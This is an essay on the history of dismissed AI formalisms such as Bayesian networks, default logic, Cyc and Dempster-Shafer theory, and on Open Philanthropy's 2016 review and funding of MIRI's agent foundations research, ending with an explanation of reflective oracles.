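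Opinion then changed within a few years. Pearl's 1986 paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with the line "Recommended by Patrick Hayes", so one of the two people behind the 1969 objection helped publish the reply. Pearl's textbook followed in 1988. Charniak (1991) described Bayesian networks as popular among researchers on uncertainty, but said they had not spread much further, probably because they were hard to understand. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* (1992), Heckerman and Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN, wrote that Bayesian networks overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors. By the mid-1990s Microsoft was using Bayesian networks in help software for ordinary customers.

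### Dismissal, neglect and adoption

People sometimes conflate this history with that of Sewall Wright, the American geneticist who in 1921 published a method of drawing arrows from causes to effects, with a number on each arrow. To find the correlation between two quantities, he multiplied the numbers along each path connecting them and added the products. Heckerman includes him among several people who developed belief networks independently. If that is right, the idea existed for more than 60 years before AI researchers used it.

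Wright's diagrams would have given an AI researcher in 1970 a helpful way to draw the problem, but not a way to solve it. They described quantities that rise and fall in proportion to one another, and they included no procedure for updating the probability of a disease as test results arrive. Animal breeders used the method for decades before sociologists took it up in the 1960s, so it was not entirely neglected.

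Geneticists were much closer to a solution in 1978, when Chris Cannings, Elizabeth Thompson and Mark Skolnick published a way to calculate probabilities on family trees. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call such schemes "remarkably similar" to Pearl's and report that nobody made the connection for another decade. The result was overlooked, but little was lost because Pearl had his own version by 1982.

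| | Began | Ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI researchers reject numerical probability | 1969 | late 1980s | 20 years |
| Few people outside genetics use Wright's diagrams | 1921 | 1960s in sociology, 1980s in AI | 40 to 60 years |
| Bayesian networks go from first methods to wide acceptance in AI | 1982 | early 1990s | 10 years |

The top row is the only case in which experts dismissed something that later succeeded. They dismissed probability theory, which was three centuries old and in daily use in other sciences, and they already had evidence against their verdict from the Leeds trial. Bayesian networks themselves were accepted about as quickly as a new formalism can be, so they are not a precedent for a formalism that needs several decades to gain acceptance.

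In one respect, though, Bayesian networks are a closer parallel to alignment formalisms than neural networks are. Probability in AI needed more mathematics, which a small number of theorists supplied. Faster computers would not have made the full table practical, since 20 more binary variables multiply its size by about a million. The theorists also had concrete problems, such as Holmes's alarm, on which anyone could check that the new method succeeded where the old one failed.

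### Graphical models after deep learning

Bayesian networks belong to a larger family, graphical models, which also includes diagrams without arrows. In the 2000s these models were among the main tools for recognizing speech, labeling images and analyzing text. Deep learning has since replaced them in most of that work. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose developers did not diagram the variables or ask experts to estimate the parameters.

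Graphical models are still used elsewhere. The conference that began in 1985 was still meeting in 2025. Epidemiologists draw causal diagrams, which Pearl developed from his networks, to decide which factors a study has to take into account. Geneticists use graphical models to calculate the risk of inherited disease. Phones use them to decode Gallager's codes. The standard method runs Pearl's message-passing algorithm on a network with loops, where it is no longer exact but in practice corrects nearly all the errors. Gallager had described the algorithm more than 20 years before Pearl.

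Whether this vindicates the supporters of probability depends on how one reads their claims. Modern language models assign a probability to every possible next word, using billions of numbers learned from text, so it is hard to argue that AI must do without numerical probabilities because the numbers are unavailable. Pearl had answered that objection by reducing how many numbers people need to supply. Deep learning, which owes little to his networks, instead gets far more numbers from data. In 1995 it would have been reasonable to say that Bayesian networks had won the argument over how AI should handle uncertainty. Probability has won that argument as of 2026, but the networks are a specialized tool. Cheeseman's stronger claim, that probability is all one needs, is still unproven, because the probabilities a language model states in its answers need not be consistent with one another.

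Bayesian networks did not resolve the other objection from 1969, about statements containing "all" and "some". A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot by itself represent a claim about every whole number. Hutter's and Garrabrant's groups took up that problem more than 40 years after the objection, in the work that led to logical induction.

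## Selection bias and the choice of comparison cases

Neural networks and numerical probability are famous as ideas that AI researchers wrongly dismissed, and they are famous because they later succeeded. Writers seldom retell a dismissal that turned out to be right, since it makes a dull story. Judging only by the cases people remember is a form of survivorship bias.

Suppose AI researchers have dismissed 1,000 ideas and were wrong about 20 of them. If half of those 20 become famous, along with about one in a hundred of the other 980, a collector of famous dismissals will find roughly ten of each. The collector may conclude that experts are wrong half the time, when the true figure is 2 percent. In general, if w is the share of dismissals that are wrong, and r₁ and r₀ are the chances that people remember a wrong one and a right one, then

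$$\frac{\text{wrong dismissals on the list}}{\text{right dismissals on the list}} = \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

Nobody knows r₁/r₀, so nobody can work back from the list to w.

The same bias can support the opposite lesson. Otto Struve proposed in 1952 that astronomers look for giant planets close to their stars, and it took them four decades to find one. In Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, the astronomer Avi Loeb infers from such late successes that other good ideas never got their chance, much as one ant in the kitchen suggests many more out of view. He is probably right that some exist, but most of the forgotten ideas may have been bad, and there is usually little evidence left to show whether a lost idea was good.

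### Lists that keep the failures

A real estimate needs a list of cases that someone drew up before anyone knew the outcomes. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, had such a list because they chaired the program of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning. The conference rejected 1,264 of 1,678 papers. Seven years later they searched for all the rejected papers and found 680. Reviewers' scores for these correlated weakly with later citations (0.22, where 1 would be perfect). Among accepted papers, the correlation was not significant. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the 414 accepted ones.

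So the reviewers had some ability to recognize weak papers, but they made at least one very large mistake. Many of the 584 missing papers were probably never published. If so, the 680 make the rejected papers look better than they were. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also found that rejection predicted fewer citations. Manuscripts rejected by one journal and later published in another received, on average, about 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the second journal.

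Neither result gives a rate for alignment formalisms, because rejecting a paper is a much milder verdict than giving up on an approach. Another major AI conference had a deadline six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions, and 72 of the rejected papers ended up there. A research team that loses its institution usually needs longer than that to find another.

### Seven approaches that people dismissed or dropped

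No comparable list exists for whole approaches to AI. The list below includes some lasting failures, but its cases were still chosen in hindsight.

| Approach | Dismissal or decline | Outcome as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer neural networks | Minsky and Papert guess in 1969 that they are "sterile"; many researchers leave again in the 1990s | The basis of the leading AI systems |
| Numerical probability | Most AI researchers reject it from 1969 to the late 1980s | Standard throughout AI |
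| Certainty factors | Researchers turn to Bayesian networks from the late 1980s | Mainly of historical interest |
| Fifth Generation logic machines | Japan's project ends in 1992 short of its goals | No lasting line of such machines |
| Circumscription | Doubts about its usefulness grow from about 1989 | A small theoretical following |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Critics attack its foundations | A continuing following and some applications |
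| Cyc | Many AI researchers write it off | Some commercial use, but no general intelligence |

Two of the seven succeeded, and that fraction means nothing. Someone else could pick seven different approaches and get six successes or none.

Calling the failures "dismissed" understates the support they had. According to Heckerman, certainty factors were once the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. The Fifth Generation project tried to build computers that would draw logical inferences on many processors at once. It received ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over ten years, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. When the project ended, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals", according to a New York Times report reproduced by San José State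 University.

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as logical rules that a machine could reason with. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work over 40 years. Marcus, in his sympathetic obituary *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, admits that many who know of the project consider it a failure.

Dempster-Shafer theory is harder to classify. It lets a reasoner assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing that belief among them. If a neighbor who is reliable 80 percent of the time reports that Holmes's alarm rang, the reasoner can assign 0.8 to "it rang" and the remaining 0.2 to "it rang or it didn't", whereas a probability distribution would have to split that 0.2 between the two.

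Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that two of the theory's basic claims contradict each other. One is that ordinary probabilities are a special case of its belief functions, and the other is that its rule for combining evidence works on any belief functions from separate bodies of evidence. *Identification and Interpretation of Belief Structure in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2017) reports "sharp criticism from many sides" and several failed attempts to interpret the theory fully in terms of probability. Yet researchers still work on the theory. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) surveys its use in statistics, and *BELIEF 2026* announced the ninth international conference on the subject, scheduled for October 2026 in Nanjing.

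### Three comparison classes

Estimating a formalism's chances requires a comparison class, which is a group of past cases similar enough that their success rate is a reasonable starting point. An alignment formalism has at least three possible comparison classes, and they lead to different estimates.

The rate at which little-cited papers gain late recognition is a poor guide to a formalism's chances. Roughly 4 to 12 in 10,000 such papers awaken after a long sleep, which would nearly settle a critic's case against a formalism if the comparison held. But a formalism is usually the subject of several papers and has people who understand it and want to continue the work, while most neglected papers have no such supporters. A paper can also count as awakened with five citations a year, which a formalism could easily get without helping anyone align an AI system. The true chance could therefore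 be higher or lower than the rate for papers.

Defenders of a formalism may prefer to compare it with other mathematical theories. Theorems stay true, and people sometimes find uses for them in distant fields. Glänzel and Garfield give the example of a 1980 paper by J. Feder that presented a mathematical model of proteins settling on a surface. It appeared in a biology journal, but most of its later citations came from physicists.

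This comparison is a better reason to wait longer than to be optimistic. Glänzel and Garfield counted 60 individual papers from 1980 that succeeded late, and only about seven of them (12 percent) were in mathematics. Nobody seems to have counted how many whole mathematical theories find a use, and finding a use in physics would not vindicate a theory meant for alignment.

The closest match is a research approach with a small continuing following, such as Dempster-Shafer theory today or neural networks in the 1970s. Such an approach can last for decades without either disappearing or taking over, so the natural prediction is that a formalism will also keep a small following. But this class has survivorship bias, because an approach drops out of it when its last supporter leaves. The approaches also have different sources of funding. Cyc's company had paying customers, while agent foundations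 depends largely on donors.

One way to reduce the bias is to take a list from an old publication and trace what happened to everything on it. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a double issue to logics for everyday reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Three papers in it launched the field. John McCarthy's circumscription still has a small following. Raymond Reiter's default logic contributed to a practical programming method. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle's proposal had technical problems, which McDermott corrected two years later, and a related logic by Robert Moore became one of the field's lasting results. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and hindsight affects even this list, because people remember the issue for starting a field.

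### Ideas and the formalisms that express them

The history of these logics also shows why it matters what is supposed to revive. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion, but people who conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Circumscription handles this by considering only situations with as few abnormalities as possible. Given the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal, it lets us infer that Tweety flies, because no known fact requires Tweety to be abnormal. Default logic instead adds rules that apply unless something contradicts them.

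Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2011), in *Origins of Answer-Set Programming*, recall that early expectations were high, but that researchers had begun to worry by about 1989. The same facts could support several incompatible sets of conclusions, with no guidance on which to choose. Researchers had proved that reasoning in these logics was at least as hard as in ordinary logic, and sometimes harder. There were no applications, and researchers were still arguing over toy examples like Tweety. Many feared that the subject was little more than "a theoretical exercise".

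In the 1990s, Marek and Truszczyński were writing a program for default logic and needed test problems of adjustable difficulty, so they borrowed some from graph theory. One was to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. They wrote one group of rules that gives every point exactly one color, and another that eliminates any set of conclusions in which connected points share a color. With three colors and three points, all connected to one another, the first group produces 27 sets of conclusions and the second leaves six. Each of the six is a solution, so the incompatible conclusions that had looked like a defect were now the answers to a search problem.

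In 1999 this became a general method, answer-set programming. By 2011 people had used it to configure products, reconstruct evolutionary trees and support decisions by space shuttle controllers. It can be seen as applying a large part of default logic, though for a different purpose from the one its inventors had in mind. Circumscription was less successful. *Minimal Model Reasoning in Description Logics* (2025) still draws on it, and *Modal Fragments* (2026) lists it among the logics whose computational difficulty researchers have classified, but this interest is theoretical.

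The Fifth Generation project shows the same split. Its designers were right that AI would need parallel hardware on a huge scale. But the parallel chips that now run AI systems mostly multiply matrices, and the machines built for logic have no comparable successors.

The more broadly someone describes an idea, the more likely it is to revive, and the weaker the evidence its revival provides for any particular version. Suppose ten formalisms express one idea and each independently has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A defender who uses the 18 percent to argue for funding one of the ten overstates that formalism's chances by a factor of about nine.

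Mathematics could therefore help with alignment even if logical induction, reflective oracles and assistance games all stay unused. But people who work on a formalism that fails may go on to find its successor, as Marek and Truszczyński did. This is a better argument for supporting researchers who are willing to change direction than for preserving their original formalism.

### Where the analogy with alignment breaks down

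Citation studies miss much of the work on alignment. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) assembled a collection that included 707 papers from a preprint server, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), and 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites. Citation indexes generally do not cover forum and blog posts, so a formalism can appear neglected in the index while people argue about it every week. Lively discussion can also make a formalism seem more widely recognized than it is, because the same dozen people may be involved each time.

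Forum discussion is a poor substitute for a considered verdict. *An alignment journal: features and policies*, written by the founders of a planned journal, says that online feedback is very uneven and often lacks deep expert review except for the most popular work. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they describe the journal as a place for foundational research, with paid reviewers who also write a summary of each paper. If the journal works, people who later judge the research will at least have a record of what experts thought and why.

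The size of the community matters too. Several late recognitions depended on rediscovery by people who did not know the original work, as with Mendel's laws, Gallager's codes and backpropagation. With only a handful of people working on agent foundations, independent rediscovery is much less likely. A small community also has fewer independent judges. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees separately reviewed 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, or roughly a quarter. When the same few people advise most of the funders, there is no second committee to reveal such disagreements. (A small community does have one advantage for a critic, who can more safely assume that the relevant people have read the work. Obscurity is then a weaker excuse.)

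Many alignment formalisms describe systems nobody has built, and this is the hardest difference from the comparison cases to get around. Neural networks could win the ImageNet contest in 2012 because everyone agreed on what counted as a correct label and the programs existed to be tested. Answer-set programming also had contests, which Marek and colleagues credit with helping to make its software fast. No one can hold such a contest for agents with unlimited computing power. Researchers can test approximations on real systems, but a defender can always blame a failure on the approximation, and a critic can say that a success wasn't due to the theory.

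This leaves alignment formalisms in much the same position as the logics of 1989, with theorems and toy examples but no agreed test. Researchers escaped that position then by finding problems to work on in another field. That option is less attractive here, because a formalism that succeeded only in another field would still have failed at alignment.

### Success by clarifying a question

Defenders of agent foundations often reply that deployment is the wrong standard. They say the formalism is meant to reduce confusion about what it means for an agent to have a goal or a belief, and that it succeeds if later researchers ask better questions. Theory does sometimes work this way. In the 1990s, for example, engineers judged Gallager's codes by how close they came to Shannon's limit.

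Almost any failure clarifies something. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that, if nothing else, showed the importance of going beyond logic, though he also says he never managed to use it. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the plan the most valuable part of the project. By that standard, it is hard to see how any project with a good plan could count as a failure.

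The claim is testable only if its defender says beforehand which question the formalism will clarify and what people outside the group will do differently because of it. It is false if, after an agreed number of years, those people still ask the question the same way, or if they changed their approach for unrelated reasons. Minsky and Papert's theorems pass this test because Rumelhart's group later cited them to explain why a network needed hidden units.

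Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it, is a less convincing example. The law comes from economics and can be explained without mathematics, so its influence is little evidence for the value of formalisms, even if, as defenders sometimes point out, alignment theorists worried about it years before others studied the problem in trained systems. An experiment that researchers designed differently because of a particular theorem, and that cited the theorem, would be better evidence, even if the theorem had appeared only in a forum post.

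## The 2016 review of MIRI's formal work and later judgments

People who give up on an alignment formalism rarely write down their reasons in detail. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recorded its reasons in 2016 while deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked experts to assess five results from MIRI's agent foundations research. Many of the reviews are public, as are MIRI's forecasts of them, so anyone can compare the verdict with what has happened in the ten years since.

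### The review

MIRI proposed results from the previous 18 months it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favored work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. The fifth was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

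Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all outside reviewers, judged how novel, difficult and significant the work was. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also judged whether it would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. He then met with two colleagues and the advisors for a day to compare impressions.

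The outside reviewers never saw two results that MIRI rated highly. One was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Christiano and Dewey reviewed it after a presentation. The other result, a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, used reflective oracles to describe agents that can learn to predict one another. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, put the chance that outsiders would like it at 40 percent or more, higher than for any paper they reviewed. Open Philanthropy left it out, possibly to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano had co-written an earlier paper on reflective oracles.

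### The verdict

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared all five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. It called the judgment about potential particularly tentative. But its advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.)

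Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of its annual budget. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for making a grant at all, including doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the staff time MIRI had spent on the review. It also warned that it would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

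Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much a paper's technical quality can differ from its relevance to AI safety. The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, used a theorem-proving system called HOL to let people reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely on heuristics rather than proofs.

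A paper on learning to predict outcomes that arrive after longer and longer delays did worst. Two outsiders agreed that it was weak. One thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other found gaps in MIRI's proof and thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive the results, plus a month or two to write a correct argument.

### Soares's forecasts and replies

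Before the reviews began, Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would consider each paper good, "meh" or bad. These are his figures, in percent, for the three papers whose reviews are public:

| Subject of the paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 20 | 60 | 20 | two lukewarm reviews |
| Learning from delayed outcomes | 8 | 57 | 35 | two negative reviews |
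| Proofs about proof checkers in HOL | 10 | 65 | 25 | one very favorable review |

The probabilities he gave to these five outcomes multiply to 0.0044, barely better than the 0.0041 he would have scored by giving every possibility one third. He was right to expect little enthusiasm overall, but he underestimated the HOL paper. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay paper's result incorrect. He later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

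MIRI had also predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about progress, because they were about equally likely either way. Before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the techniques that eventually matter to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

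He may be right about how good ideas look in hindsight, but bad ideas can look simple too. A group that expects experts to be unimpressed by its successes needs another way for outsiders to recognize a failure. The HOL review also shows that outsiders could be impressed.

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He found neither of the papers on probability and prediction compelling by itself. One gave a method that respects logic, so the probabilities it assigns to mutually exclusive statements add up to at most 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, so it considers a distant digit of pi as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simplest ways of achieving these two properties turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine the properties led to logical induction.

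He did defend the papers on some points. A reviewer asked why the delay paper had not used a standard forecasting method, and Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. When another complained that MIRI's algorithms took exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

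His main disagreement with the advisors, which no review of five papers could have resolved, was about AI development. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people would lack a principled understanding of how it reasoned. But he expected this to make alignment much harder than the advisors expected, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

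### Technical quality and the 2017 reversal

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a very positive review of logical induction was a major reason for renewing and increasing its support earlier than expected. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with that background who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

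The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical of the research on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* adds that the grant of $1.25 million a year was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget and depended on MIRI raising the other half.

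The change also settled a bet. After reading the 2016 review, a critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would not be more favorable. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, took the other side and won. The critic had agreed to donate the money to a charity of Shulman's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI. The bet was a good test of whether the funder would change its mind, but Shulman could have won even if the research was useless for aligning AI.

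We cannot tell from the grant alone whether the first verdict was premature or Open Philanthropy found a more sympathetic reviewer, because both the reviewer and the work under review had changed. Reviewers often disagree about the same work, as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2014. One enthusiastic review is also weaker evidence if the funder asked many people. If one expert in ten would be enthusiastic about any competent paper on the subject, a funder who asked ten experts would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked.

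What happened to the papers is better evidence. One outsider predicted that the delay paper's methods and results would not lead to significant future work, but by Soares's account they had already helped produce logical induction. An advisor did better with the companion paper on logical relations. The advisor doubted that the paper itself would be useful, but was more interested in MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning and could imagine that leading to useful work. The advisor also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

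The reviewers were mostly right about the papers they reviewed, but the judgment that MIRI had made limited progress was premature, because it came just before MIRI finished the result those papers led to. In 2026, "unimpressive" still fairly describes the two intermediate papers, which Soares hardly defended as separate achievements, but it does not fit logical induction. Open Philanthropy had partly allowed for this in 2016, when it wrote that it would remain uncertain about the new result until MIRI had written it up.

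### Relevance and the shortage of time

The enthusiastic review did much less to settle whether MIRI's research would make AI safer. Dewey had addressed this question in an essay earlier in 2017. He thought that if the research reached maturity and people did little other alignment work, there was about a 20 percent chance that it would significantly help them build aligned AI. He lowered his estimate to about 10 percent when he allowed for other alignment research.

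He had three main reasons. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, and even some who took alignment seriously did not. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

Dewey knew that work can be valuable even if it has few supporters. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He based this belief on the views of a handful of philosophers who had examined the work closely. He could not find comparable support among AI researchers for the rest of the agenda, so he was unwilling to blame its unpopularity on poor communication alone.

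Soares replied that basic theory had proved useful in AI before, and cited Bayes and Pearl. He also thought that small early design choices could make a system very hard to align later. He compared these to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of text, which has caused security flaws ever since. Pearl is a good precedent, but he had test problems such as the burglar alarm. Dewey was asking for something like that, and said that a successful application to current systems would be most likely to change his mind.

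Dewey's preferred alternative is now part of ordinary practice, in that developers train their leading models partly on human feedback. Whether this makes very capable systems safe is still disputed, so its wide use does not prove he was right about alignment.

The 2016 advisors said that MIRI's research would probably not help if deep learning led to advanced AI within 20 years. Their point looks stronger now that half of that time has passed and the leading systems are neural networks that already do a great deal of skilled work. This rapid progress makes the advisors' condition more likely to be met, but it is not in itself evidence that the research would not help. The people building these systems have so far found little use for MIRI's formalisms, which is evidence that it would not.

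MIRI itself moved away from agent foundations in stages. In May 2016, while the funder was still assessing it, MIRI announced a second agenda closer to machine learning. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort was the mostly unpublished work that it later judged a failure. In *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023), MIRI said that technical research was "no longer our top priority" and that public communication had taken its place. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to slow AI development.

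Before parting with the agent foundations team that June, MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. The researcher Abram Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that engaging with this process, and later looking for jobs and grants, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

MIRI continued to praise the research, calling some of the team's work "stellar" in its announcement. An employee quoted in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) considered the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is an insider's opinion, and it is easier to influence discussions than to influence AI systems.

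MIRI's leaders eventually reached a practical position close to that of the 2016 advisors, but for nearly opposite reasons. The advisors doubted that safe AI would require this kind of theory. Soares and Yudkowsky had thought people would need it, but came to believe it would not be ready. MIRI's decision therefore does not show that the advisors were right about what alignment requires.

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that giving up on the agenda for lack of time was "at best premature". He argued that nobody knows how much time there is and that policy might provide more. Even if today's methods can align AI that is about as capable as people, they may fail on far more capable systems, which would then require deeper theory. He also thought that moving mathematicians to machine learning would gain little, because work on language models was no longer so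 short of money and people's skills are not interchangeable.

The argument about skills is the most practical of these, since it means less is lost by continuing even if success is unlikely. Manheim's claim that foundational research had already informed practical safety work is weaker. He mentioned work on deception and on systems that learn the wrong goal, but commenters objected that the early thinking on those subjects was conceptual and contained little mathematics. Manheim replied that they were defining mathematical research too narrowly. But under a broader definition, these successes, like Goodhart's law, are little evidence for the value of theorems. He conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much weight to give longer timelines.

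### Funding and the 2026 retrospective

Open Philanthropy kept supporting MIRI after the 2017 grant, giving about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. This brought its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million. These grants were for MIRI as a whole, at a time when it worked mainly on things other than agent foundations, so the total greatly overstates Open Philanthropy's confidence in that research.

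In 2026 Richard Ngo published *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* on LessWrong. It drew long arguments in the comments and a separate response, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. Ngo once worked at DeepMind and now does agent foundations research. He acknowledges the conflict of interest, but says he was fairly dismissive of the subject during his first five years in AI safety. He argues that Open Philanthropy made a serious mistake by following conventional prestige. MIRI had seen the importance of AI risk years before Open Philanthropy did, and Ngo thinks this should have earned it far more money.

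MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, while Russell's new center at Berkeley received about $5.5 million. By Ngo's figures, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and almost $10 million to university groups, so MIRI's $3.75 million was less than a tenth of that year's AI safety funding. Two of the four advisors from the 2016 review, Christiano and Amodei, were working at OpenAI by then, as Open Philanthropy disclosed. Their ties to OpenAI are a reason to want more independent judges, although Christiano had tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

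Ngo is right that MIRI's early warnings were evidence of good judgment, and Open Philanthropy had counted them in MIRI's favor. But recognizing a danger early is different from finding the mathematics that will prevent it. The 2016 reviews also contain specific objections to the papers, and prestige does not explain those objections.

A critic in the comments also pointed out that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for this. Ngo asked for proof that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. The critic cited MIRI's failure to retract it clearly and a former employee's recollection, which is suggestive but not proof. Ngo added that the plan began with solving the theory, so it would have done little harm if the theory failed.

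Another critic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin. This argument again shows survivorship bias, though he granted that some fields have remained messy. A third critic, whose work had contributed to the proofs about cooperating programs, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI now under development. He called agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved funding.

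Ngo's account is most convincing on how a funder's early choices can affect the evidence it sees later. Dewey counted the lack of support among AI researchers against the agenda twice, as a sign that the work was less promising and as a reason to expect that funding it would attract fewer people to the field. But researchers tend to go where there are jobs. If a funder gives little to an approach because it has few supporters, the approach will probably still have few supporters at the next review, whatever its merits.

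Even so, the 2016 grant looks reasonable in hindsight. It kept the research going at about its existing size, which Dewey thought was the right way to learn whether the work deserved more support. Open Philanthropy increased its funding about a year later, when it saw better evidence. MIRI completed logical induction without the larger grant. Nobody can say what four to six more researchers would have found. By 2017 MIRI was focusing mainly on other work, so some of them might not have stayed on agent foundations for long.

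## What became of logical induction, reflective oracles and assistance games

MIRI introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and logical induction in 2016, and researchers at Berkeley introduced assistance games in 2016. All three have appeared in new work since 2025, which might be the start of delayed recognition. A formalism would qualify only if it had gone through a period of neglect and people outside its original circle were now using it for something an alternative could not do.

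### Programs that predict one another

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation will run forever, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. A cleverer method would also fail in some cases, because a program could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) got around this in *Reflective Oracles* with an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

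A query to the oracle O consists of a program M and a probability p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and M may itself use the oracle. For programs that always halt and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if

$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any odds.

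Take a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always returns 0, and if the oracle always answers 0, the program always returns 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The program then returns 1 with probability 0.3, which is less than one half, so the rule requires the oracle to answer 0 every time. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 with probability one half, because the program then also returns 1 with probability one half, the only case in which the rule allows random answers.

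Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can obey the rule for all such programs at once. An agent can use it to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. If u(a) is the value of the outcome of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than one half. The oracle's answer is the better action. In their example, action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15. If those amounts are worth 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20.

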